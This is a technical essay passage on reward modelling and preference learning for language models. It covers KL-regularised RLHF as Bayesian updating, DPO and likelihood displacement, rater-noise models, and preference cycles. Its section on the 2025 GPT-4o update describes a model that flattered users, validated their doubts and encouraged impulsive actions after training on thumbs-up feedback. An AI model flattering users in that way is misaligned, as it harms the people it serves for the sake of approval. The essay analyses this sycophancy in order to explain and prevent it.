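A small τ can make the policy favour an answer much more strongly than raters do. Suppose the reference model gives A and B equal probability and the reward model puts A one point ahead, so raters choose A 73% of the time. With τ = 1, the optimal policy also gives A 73% of the time. With τ = 0.1, the odds become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, and the policy gives A more than 99.99% of the time. Jiao and colleagues explain this by defining a human-preference distribution proportional to exp(r). The optimal policy π* is then proportional to the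 reference model multiplied by that distribution to the power 1/τ. Setting τ to 0.1 therefore has the same effect as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring A by 2.7 to 1, though no rater has supplied any of them. Ouyang and colleagues used a τ of 0.02, which is equivalent to fifty such pieces.

A probability of 99.99% would be badly overconfident as a prediction of what the next rater will choose, but it may be sensible as a rule for choosing answers, since always giving the more popular answer pleases the most people. In that case π* is a decision rule, and having the form of a posterior does not make it a belief about anyone's preferences.

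### Objections and replies

As further support for their view, Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF works because it fits a distribution, not because it maximizes reward. Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answer, a problem they call distribution collapse. In practice, training on reward alone has made text less fluent and more repetitive. Other methods fit a language model to a target distribution without reinforcement learning, and one of them gets results comparable to those of RLHF.

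Critics reply that a good decision is usually not random. Once a system has accounted for its uncertainty, it should give the answer that looks best, so a policy that always gives the same best answer has not failed. Developers who want ten varied answers can reward variety, which seems more direct than keeping the policy close to text from the web.

Korbak and colleagues would not want a model to produce only one text, even if that text really were the best. For tasks such as translation, where one good answer may be enough, they would still keep a full distribution because developers can use it to measure the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor. Neither reason requires that distribution to be π*. A different defence is that staying close to the original model limits the damage from bad feedback, since people may never be able to give reliable feedback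 on some difficult questions, such as whether a complicated claim is true. And if the aim is a model that predicts the world well, feedback can select some of its predictions without distorting the rest.

A further objection is that the penalty may be only a practical device that keeps the policy trying different answers and slows its changes so that the reward model stays accurate. If so, other limits should work just as well, and PPO already has one. Many reasoning-model training programs remove the penalty by setting τ to zero, which partly supports this objection. Without the penalty, the optimum is no longer a posterior. But those programs mostly use automatic checks, so they are weak evidence about learned rewards.

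The argument is also less natural for a model that searches the web or talks to people. What happens next depends partly on the outside world, so the model seems more like a decision-maker than a distribution over texts. One can still treat it as a separate distribution for each situation, but the developers arguably want the single best action in each one.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why the average reward during RLHF training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help in choosing settings such as τ.

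The Bayesian interpretation has still proved useful as a source of algorithms. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to improve agents built on commercial models whose weights the researchers could not change. The method treats the fixed model as the prior and samples from the posterior directly. It runs several attempts in parallel, uses a small trained network to predict the reward of each, and periodically drops unpromising attempts and copies promising ones. On tests of online shopping, scientific experiments and Minecraft-style crafting, it did better than prompting alone. With enough attempts, it also beat policy gradient training of models whose weights were available. The rewards came from the test environments, however, so the experiment shows that the mathematics is useful but doesn't test whether it can infer what people want.

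### Direct preference optimization

The third posterior, over policy weights, does use judgments directly. Rafailov and colleagues arrived at it by running the formula for π* backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = τ log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + τ log Z

Every policy is thus the optimum for some reward function, which can be read off from how much the policy differs from the reference model. Z is hard to calculate, because it is a sum over all possible answers, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so Z cancels:

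P(A preferred to B) = σ(τ log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − τ log[π(B)/π_ref(B)])

In direct preference optimization (DPO), the policy's own weights are the unknown parameters in the likelihood of each judgment. Training adjusts those weights to make the observed judgments as probable as possible. DPO needs no separate reward model and does not generate answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after a correction for multiple testing.

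DPO uses judgments directly, but it lacks the other features that make direct Bayesian updating attractive. It is not local in parameters or outputs, because each step changes weights that are used for every prompt. It also records no uncertainty, because standard DPO produces only one set of weights. With weight decay, those weights are a maximum a posteriori estimate, just as in a reward model. The reference model appears inside the likelihood, as the zero point for each answer's score, and does not act as a prior over the weights.

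This does little to restrain the policy. For example, if the dataset contains only one comparison, in which A was chosen over B, the loss approaches zero as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of τ and however small A's remaining probability is.

### Does choosing A make A more likely?

A rater who picks A would probably expect the model to give A more often. DPO does not guarantee this, because its loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. If A falls from 20% to 10% while B falls from 20% to 1%, the ratio improves from 1 to 10. The 29 percentage points that A and B lose go to answers that nobody compared.

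In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the preferred answers' average log-probability during such training. They produced it using just one prompt, two one-word answers and one preference between them. They repeated each test on ten randomly chosen prompts and recorded how far the preferred word's probability fell at its lowest point.

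| Model | Preferred word | Rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Among the words that gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

The last case is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same word. In the others, much of it moved to words with a different or opposite meaning. Probability can shift in the same way between full answers. When Razin and colleagues tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests through preference training, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

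They trace the problem to pairs whose two answers the model represents similarly. Whatever the answers have in common cancels in the update, so the model moves along the direction in which they differ. "No" and "Never" are both negative, so the difference between them may have little to do with saying no. Removing the pairs with the most similar answers largely prevented the loss of refusals.

Part of the decline may be a mathematical consequence of how developers train the reference model. Before DPO, they often train it to imitate the chosen answers. If it reproduced their distribution perfectly, the average of log[π/π_ref] over those answers would equal −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is never positive, so any change to the policy would lower their average log-probability. A real reference model matches the chosen answers only roughly, so the decline is not inevitable, though *Reinforcement Learning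 for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes work that concludes from this kind of argument that it is.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, give a different explanation. They prove that the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty for leaving the reference model covers only the compared answers. If some other answer scores at least as high as both of them, the solution cuts each compared answer's probability to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its original value. Their alternative loss uses a penalty that is smallest when an answer keeps its original probability. On Reddit summaries, this loss reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

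Adding a term that rewards the model for reproducing the chosen answers also helps. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports that the decline was largely absent with such a term, but it did not test the same training without the term. Razin and colleagues found this remedy less effective than removing similar pairs. The choice of remedy matters most when few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and suggests that displacement can contribute.

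The rater expects that a judgment in favour of A will never count against A, a property mathematicians call monotonicity. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, prove that DPO has a weak form of it. If training has reached a well-defined minimum, giving a very small weight to a new comparison that favours A over B cannot reduce A's lead. They found no such regularity in the individual answers' scores. In single training steps on six Llama models, the chosen answer's score sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and so did the rejected answer's. Raters who noticed this might misreport their preferences to get the result they want, as tactical voters do.

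### When a Bayesian update has this property

Bayes' rule guarantees that a hypothesis becomes more probable if it gave the user's judgment a higher probability than the average across all the hypotheses. In the first brevity example, w = +1 gave the user's choice a probability of 0.73 when the average was 0.50, so the probability of w = +1 rose. This guarantee applies to "the user likes short answers" because that is a hypothesis about the user, but it doesn't apply to A's score.

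A general identity gives the condition for the score. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves it for the step from π_ref to π*, but the algebra works for any update that multiplies a distribution by a factor and rescales it. For a choice of A over B, with β = 1, it becomes

change in expected r(A) = Cov(r(A), L) / E[L], where L = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The covariance and the average are taken over the prior distribution, before the judgment. A's expected score therefore rises only if the probability of choosing A tends to be higher when A's score is higher. When the scores have a joint Gaussian prior, this means that the variance of A's score must exceed the covariance between A's and B's scores.

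Bayesian updating can fail this test. In an example from Fageot and colleagues, answer A has features (1, 0) and answer B has features (2, 0), where the first feature could be length in paragraphs. If the two weights have independent standard normal priors, the variance of A's score is 1 and its covariance with B's score is 2. After the user chooses A, the exact posterior mean score is −0.41 for A and −0.83 for B. A third answer with features (0, 1) stays at zero, so it moves ahead of A although the user never compared the two.

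This inference may be right, since someone who prefers one paragraph to two may well prefer a single line to either. It goes wrong if the user liked something about A that the features don't capture.

The condition for DPO is very similar. For one small step, A's log-probability rises if

∇log π(A) · ∇log π(A) > ∇log π(A) · ∇log π(B)

Razin and colleagues' similarity measure has the same form but uses sums of the network's internal representations instead of the gradients. In each case, A must overlap more with itself than with B.

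Some priors always pass the test. If the scores are independent, choosing A over B raises A's expected score, lowers B's and leaves the others unchanged. Fageot and colleagues prove that the maximum a posteriori estimate with independent, equally wide Gaussian priors is monotone for any set of comparisons, but such a model learns nothing about answers that nobody has compared. They also prove that a model can generalize and stay monotone if each item's score is the sum of a category score and an individual score. In their example, the items are YouTube videos and the categories are channels. Random features rarely guaranteed monotonicity when items far outnumbered features, and a language model has vastly more possible answers than features.

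A policy may not give A more often after A's score rises, because another answer's score may rise more. Suppose A, B and C start with equal expected scores and variances of 1. The covariance is 0.9 between A and B, 0.8 between A and C, and 0.5 between B and C. If the rater chooses A over B, the straight-line approximation used earlier raises A's expected score by 0.05 and C's by 0.14. If a policy starts with equal probabilities for the three answers and then follows π* with τ = 0.1, the probability of A falls from 33% to 25%, while that of C rises to 65%.

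This is likelihood displacement without DPO, caused here by the prior. A and B are so alike that the choice is mainly evidence for whatever distinguishes A from B, and C has more of that than A does. To guarantee that A's probability rises, A's score must rise relative to every other answer's. Bareilles and colleagues prove that independent scores meet this condition, but a system with independent scores cannot apply what it learns from one answer to another.

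## Assumptions about how reliable each judgment is

A likelihood term includes an assumption about how people make mistakes. Direct Bayesian updating and reward-model fine-tuning usually assume the same three things:

- Mistakes are independent. Once the scores are fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.
- Mistakes become rarer as the gap in quality widens, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
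- Mistakes have no direction. Flattery, for example, doesn't push raters towards an answer unless it really makes the answer better.

Griffith's accuracy formula drops the second assumption, because it gives every judgment the same chance of being right, but it keeps the other two.

### A lead of three votes

Suppose six people prefer answer A and three prefer answer B, so A leads by three votes. If the system assumes that raters are right 90% of the time, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 9. The odds that A is better are then 9³, or 729 to 1, and the posterior probability is 0.999. If the raters are right only 60% of the time, the factor should be 1.5, which gives odds of 3.4 to 1 and a probability of 0.77. Over many such votes, the system's predicted error rate would be one in 730, while its actual error rate would be almost one in four.

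A reward model fitted to the same nine votes gives A a lead of 0.69 points, because that gap corresponds to two thirds of raters choosing A. It also ranks A first, so it is wrong just as often. But the 0.69 only describes how people vote, and the model gives no probability that A is the better answer.

The false 0.999 can do extra harm if the system uses it to decide what to do next. The system may have good reason to ask a tenth person at 0.77, but it has little reason to do so at 0.999.

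A Bayesian system can avoid this by treating accuracy as unknown. Suppose it starts by assuming that raters are equally likely to be 90% or 60% accurate. A 6–3 vote for A is about seven times as probable with the less accurate raters, so the probability of 60% accuracy rises to 0.88, and the probability that A is better is 0.80. A 3–0 vote has the same lead but is more probable with the more accurate raters, and the probability that A is better is then 0.94.

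### One opinion counted three times

If two of the three raters in a 3–0 vote for A copied the third, there is only one independent opinion. The probability that A is better should then be 0.90 if raters are 90% accurate, or 0.60 if they are 60% accurate. With 90% accuracy, a system that treats the votes as independent still calculates 0.999.

Even occasional copying makes unanimous votes much weaker evidence. Suppose that in one comparison out of ten, everyone repeats one person's opinion, and otherwise the raters judge independently with 90% accuracy. Three unanimous votes then give odds of 68 to 1 instead of 729 to 1. Ten unanimous votes give only 40 to 1, whereas the independent formula gives about 3.5 billion to 1. Ten unanimous votes are weaker evidence than three because they are more likely to result from copying, since independent raters who each make mistakes 10% of the time all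 agree less often in a larger group.

Raters can also make the same mistake without copying each other, for example because they read the same misleading instructions or believe the same outdated fact.

Double counting affects point estimates too. In the earlier example with one brevity weight and a prior variance of 1, a single choice of the shorter answer gave a best-fitting weight of 0.40. Entering that choice three times raises it to 0.88.

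### Where a wrong likelihood leads

More data doesn't necessarily correct a wrong likelihood. After n independent judgments, the posterior is proportional to

prior × exp(n × average log-likelihood)

As n grows, the average settles at its expected value under people's real behaviour, and multiplying by n magnifies any difference between parameter values. The posterior therefore concentrates on the value that minimizes

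KL(real choices ‖ predicted choices)

provided there is a single such value and the prior doesn't exclude it. Maximum likelihood has the same limit. With enough data, a reward model and a Bayesian system that share a formula will therefore make the same mistake, and the Bayesian system will be almost certain of it.

The severity of the error depends on which assumption is wrong. If raters are 60% accurate but the model's accuracy parameter is set to 90%, the posterior is overconfident while judgments are being collected, but it eventually favours the better answer because that answer's lead keeps growing.

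If 10% of clicks are random regardless of the gap between two scores, the fitted scores keep the same order, but large gaps shrink more than small ones. A true gap of five points becomes a fitted gap of 2.8, while a true gap of one point becomes 0.89.

Errors that consistently favor one kind of answer are worse. Suppose flattery makes an answer seem two points better when raters choose. A flattering answer that is one point worse than its rival then seems one point better, and raters choose it 73% of the time. The posterior settles on a one-point lead for the worse answer. The KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities is zero, so testing the model on more clicks of the same kind would never reveal the problem.

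### How close does the model of people have to be?

Most research on this question concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions instead of their comparisons. The usual model, Boltzmann rationality, resembles Bradley–Terry. It assumes that people are more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value, and β again sets how consistently they do so.

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in this model are harmless when data are unlimited. A wrong β is harmless because the inferred reward still ranks every possible policy correctly. No other error in the model has that guarantee. If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, the model also works for many other kinds of behaviour, including any in which people take every action sometimes and the best ones most often.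 But a mistake about how heavily people discount the future, or about how their actions affect the world, can make the wrong policy look best.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour. Roughly, the condition means that if an action becomes less attractive as a reward parameter rises, it cannot become more attractive again as the parameter rises further. They also proved that, when actions are continuous, a tiny difference between real and assumed behaviour can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, but their proof requires a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions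 in the dataset, which is unlikely in practice.

In their experiments, the reward error shrank as the model of human behavior became more accurate. This held for simulated biases such as short-sightedness, and for a model based on ten people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, many of whom failed to allow for gravity and crashed.

The constant in that bound can be large. In a pairwise comparison, a rater who chooses A 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6 points, and one who chooses A 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.9. A difference of nine choices in a thousand therefore changes the gap by 2.3 points, whereas near an even split it would change the gap by only 0.04.

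Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the size of the errors as well as whether the ranking survives, and concluded that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. The earlier simulations in Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), *Human irrationality*, may offer the most useful practical advice. Assuming Boltzmann rationality when people had some other bias badly damaged the inference, but assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often enough to do much better. For preference judgments, this suggests that including a term for flattery or length matters more than estimating β precisely.

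### Making each judgment count for less

A simple remedy for overconfidence is to temper the likelihood, which means raising it to a power η between 0 and 1 before multiplying it by the prior. If one opinion is counted three times, η = 1/3 gives exactly the right answer. If the system assumes raters are 90% accurate but they are really 60% accurate, η would have to be 0.18. However, choosing η requires some idea of how wrong the likelihood is.

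Tempering also can't correct a directional error. Multiplying the log-likelihood by a constant leaves its peak in the same place, so the posterior still converges on the flattering answer, only more slowly.

A robust likelihood instead allows for some clicks that have nothing to do with quality. If 10% of clicks are random, then

P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 × σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05

Christiano and colleagues used this form in their 2017 experiments. A single choice can change the odds between two hypotheses by at most a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19, however large the score gap. When a reward model trains on this likelihood, a click that contradicts a six-point lead produces about 4% of its usual gradient. The drawback, as with PreferenceEKF's constant noise setting, is that the model's real mistakes take longer to correct.

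Other methods build robustness into policy training. Liu and colleagues describe one that converges on the right answer if either the preference model or the model of the reference policy is correct. They also describe methods that train against the worst plausible distortion of the judgments.

### Estimating each rater's reliability

Both tempering and the robust formula treat all raters alike. A common alternative gives each rater a separate β, but Liu and colleagues point out that the same person may be reliable on some topics but not others. Some recent methods therefore let β depend on the type of prompt or the rater's background.

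With several judgments per comparison, a system can estimate who is reliable and which answer is better at the same time. Statisticians have done this since 1979. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the idea to language models in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Each rater has a table of probabilities for choosing A, choosing B or declaring a tie, given each possible true preference. The method alternates between two steps:

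1. Use the current tables and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true preference.
2. Re-estimate each rater's table from how often their verdicts match those probable preferences.

If a rater who is 90% accurate chooses A and two raters who are each 60% accurate choose B, the odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1. The method therefore favours A even though most of the raters chose B.

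RGPO then trains the policy on the inferred preferences and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. The weighting is mild. With the formula the researchers chose, an evenly split pair still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on two datasets, MultiPref (10,461 comparisons, 227 raters) and part of HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref with DPO, adding RGPO raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6% and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from inferring the preferences. Weighting by agreement without that step gave an Arena-Hard win rate of 42.5%, below ordinary DPO.

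RGPO did not always improve results. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MultiPref, it lowered DPO's Arena-Hard score from 78.2% to 77.1%. Its largest improvement on HelpSteer2 came where the original training had failed badly. SimPO, a DPO variant, had reduced Llama's Arena-Hard score from 36.9% to 6.1%, and RGPO brought it back only to 26.1%. The researchers tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

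Part of the benefit may come from discarding difficult pairs. RGPO classified 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under simple vote counting, and left them out of training. Dropping the pairs raters said they were least confident about also helped on Arena-Hard, but less (45.2%).

Some MultiPref raters received reliability scores below 0.4, mostly because they had judged very few pairs. RGPO keeps only a point estimate for each rater, so it can't distinguish a careless rater from one who has judged too few pairs to assess. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the researchers used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for the rater's identity.

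RGPO measures a rater's reliability by their agreement with other raters. If most raters like flattery and one doesn't, that rater will look unreliable, and RGPO will give their judgments less influence. It also assumes that every comparison has one true preference, which is false when people want different things.

### Judgments with no preference behind them

A rater may also have no preference to report. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether raters have a preference before deciding how to combine their judgments. They draw on research on surveys and decision-making.

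A *non-attitude* is an answer that someone gives without having an opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. In a 1964 study, Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were almost unrelated. A *constructed preference* is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever comes to mind. For example, people respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing.

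Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of both in two datasets. PRISM contains conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, along with their ratings of the answers. The example about the South African president comes from PRISM. In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points.

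| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference in rating | 23.7 | 16.3 |

The PluriHarms figure is based on 673 observations of only seven pairs of prompts. In four of those pairs, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so different ratings could be sensible. The other three pairs are a fairer test because the two prompts in each have the same meaning. On these, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

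In PRISM, the researchers also examined 44 cases in which someone had rated an identical prompt and answer differently. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors such as careless reading and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one example of a constructed preference, the same person gave ratings of 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

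This sample is small, and it can't show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected it from pairs they already knew to be inconsistent. The classification is also partly circular. An inconsistency counts as a non-attitude when the content gives people nothing to have a preference about, so contradictory ratings of a greeting fall into that category almost by definition. People may instead have been rating the greeting against their expectations, which may have changed between occasions.

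In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Background, ideology and personality explained almost none of the inconsistency, so developers couldn't easily screen for it in advance.

That result shows that the choice of raters matters, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model.

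Perhaps the best reply to Ghafouri and colleagues is that a developer could use a richer noise model, with separate parameters for each rater and each item, so that the likelihood would automatically discount unreliable judgments. They accept that such models are possible but answer that different kinds of response need different treatment. A non-attitude contains no information about values, while a constructed preference contains some, provided the wording stays the same. A single noise distribution hides that difference, and ordinary noise models are also poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissiveness.

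The reply is right in principle, because a likelihood can include the possibility that the rater has no preference. Suppose that half the time a rater has no preference about a pair and clicks at random, and that otherwise they choose the better answer 90% of the time. If they see the same pair twice and contradict themselves, the probability that they have no preference rises from 0.50 to 0.74. But this calculation requires repeated questions, and most preference datasets have hardly any. Asking a small share of questions twice, as the researchers suggest, would help the noise modellers too.

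Repeating judgments can't detect every problem, because two raters can each be perfectly consistent while judging different qualities. For example, one might take "helpful" to mean "informative" and the other might take it to mean "comforting."

### Changing the question

Developers can also try to make people's judgments fit the model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses one point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Raters learned these rules, then compared short clips of the vehicle.

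People who know the rules may still compare clips by the total points earned in each (partial return) or by how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones (regret). A clip of a vehicle collecting a coin while heading away from its destination can be preferred under partial return but not under regret. Most RLHF methods for tasks with several steps assume partial return, but regret fitted people's unprompted choices better.

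The researchers tried to move raters towards one measure or the other:

| Intervention | Raters per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the measure beside each clip | 39–43 | Significant | Significant |
| Training raters to use it | 10 | Significant | Significant |
| Training on one game, judging another | 10 | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Significant | Not significant |

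Rewording the question takes the least effort of these. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted people's choices towards partial return. The reward functions learned from the new judgments usually improved too. Raters trained to use partial return followed it more closely, but their judgments produced worse reward functions than those of untrained raters.

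The groups were small, and the results may not carry over to language models. When people judge a single complete answer, the difference between these measures mostly disappears. Researchers also can't display the true measure when nobody knows the true reward. Still, the wording result suggests that the phrasing of a question can affect the preferences people report, so "Which answer is more accurate?" and "Which answer do you like more?" may need different likelihood terms.

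### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

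The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The thumbs data were probably not the only cause, as changes to memory and to the use of recent data may also have contributed. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

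OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. User trials like this one measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If flattery biases those measures too, a trial can confirm that people favour flattering answers without showing that the answers are good for them.

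A Bayesian update with the same likelihood would not have avoided this. If the likelihood treats a thumbs up as evidence of quality and has no term for flattery, the posterior concentrates on the conclusion that flattery improves answers as clicks accumulate. The update could even have given the thumbs data more influence than OpenAI did, because developers choose the weight of each reward signal, whereas in Bayes' rule the weight grows with the number of judgments. Millions of clicks treated as independent would outweigh a few thousand careful expert ratings.

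A likelihood with a separate term for appeal could have helped. Suppose flattery changes an answer's real quality by r points and its appeal at the moment of clicking by a further b points. The clicks depend only on the sum, r + b. If r and b have independent normal priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and unlimited clicks show that the sum is 1, the posterior for r has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. There is still a 24% probability that flattery makes answers worse, and more clicks cannot reduce it. The usual likelihood sets b to zero, so the same clicks would imply that r is exactly 1.

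To separate r from b, the system needs judgments that flattery affects differently, such as expert reviews or users' opinions weeks later. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would use both kinds of evidence, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction and taking testers' doubts more seriously. But somebody has to suspect flattery before they can add b to the model. In this case, OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the release.

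Keeping a separate posterior for each user would have stopped one person's thumbs up from making the model more flattering for everyone. But it would not have protected the users who rewarded flattery themselves, who may be the people a sycophantic model harms most.

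## Judgments that conflict, within one person and between people

Two judgments can contradict each other by chance, as when a rater who prefers A to B picks A only four times in five. β describes this noise, and enough repetitions will still reveal which answer scores higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same answer 68% of the time. Raters with stable preferences who pick their preferred answer four times in five would repeat their choice equally often (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Other contradictions persist however much data there is, because no single set of scores can predict how often people choose each answer.

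The Bradley–Terry model can help distinguish conflicting judgments that fit a single set of scores from those that don't. If raters choose A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 2.25, so they should choose A over C 69% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, no single set of scores fits all three percentages, although A is still the favourite. If they usually choose C over A, their preferences form a cycle.

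Statisticians have recently improved the tests for such violations. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (2026) tests whether at least one ranking is consistent with the majority choices between pairs. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) test the stricter requirement that the differences between items sum to zero around every loop. Their tests apply to comparisons that record a margin as well as a winner. Singh and Davidov found substantial, previously unrecognized violations in real data.

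Small samples rarely show whether a cycle of preferences is real or just noise. Suppose judgments favor answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. With three judgments per pair, a likelihood-ratio test against the Bradley–Terry model gives p = 0.31. At the same split, it takes about 12 judgments per pair to get below 0.05, and most preference datasets contain far fewer.

### Cycles

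Suppose raters choose answer A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Each answer wins one comparison and loses the other by the same margin, so the best-fitting scores are equal, and a reward model would predict an even split for every pair. A Bayesian system with the same likelihood would become more certain of that prediction as judgments accumulated. If the scores have independent priors with variance 1, the gap between any two has a standard deviation of about 0.49 after ten judgments per pair and 0.05 after a thousand.

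The equal scores also depend on raters having compared all three pairs equally often. If they had compared only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores would be 1.39, 0.69 and 0. The model would then predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although C wins two thirds of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model's scores depend on which answers the raters compared. As the policy changes, it produces new answers, and the old scores may no longer fit best.

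A group can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three router answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is Condorcet's paradox. A single rater can also produce a cycle by judging sometimes by brevity and sometimes by completeness. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers this explanation for cycles in the choices of language models, which now supply much of the feedback used in training. A model may switch between several consistent rankings, so its choices look incoherent when pooled.

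How often cycles occur depends on how much people disagree. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) finds that about 6% of all possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1. But this result relies on assumptions about how varied people's rankings are, and real raters usually agree that some answers are bad. A cycle may also involve only mediocre answers, and then it hardly affects which answer the policy should give.

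### Training without a single score

One remedy is to replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes both answers and returns the probability that a rater prefers the first. It can represent a cycle because it doesn't score answers individually, but this also leaves the policy with no score to maximize.

Munos and colleagues instead look for a policy whose answers raters prefer at least half the time, whatever other policy it is compared with. This policy is the Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each policy's score is how often raters prefer its answers to the other's. In the two-thirds cycle, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half its comparisons against any other policy.

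They argue that such mixtures reflect a divided population better than a reward model does, and are less sensitive to small changes in the mix of raters. In their example, each of three groups cares about only one of the three pairs and chooses at random on the others. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of raters, the fitted scores differ by only 0.03 to 0.07. But with Ouyang's τ of 0.02 and a reference model that gives all three answers equal probability, the optimal policy gives one answer 82% of the time and another only 3%. If the first group is slightly larger than the others instead of slightly smaller, those two probabilities swap. The equilibrium without a KL penalty gives the three answers 35%, 35% and 30% of the time.

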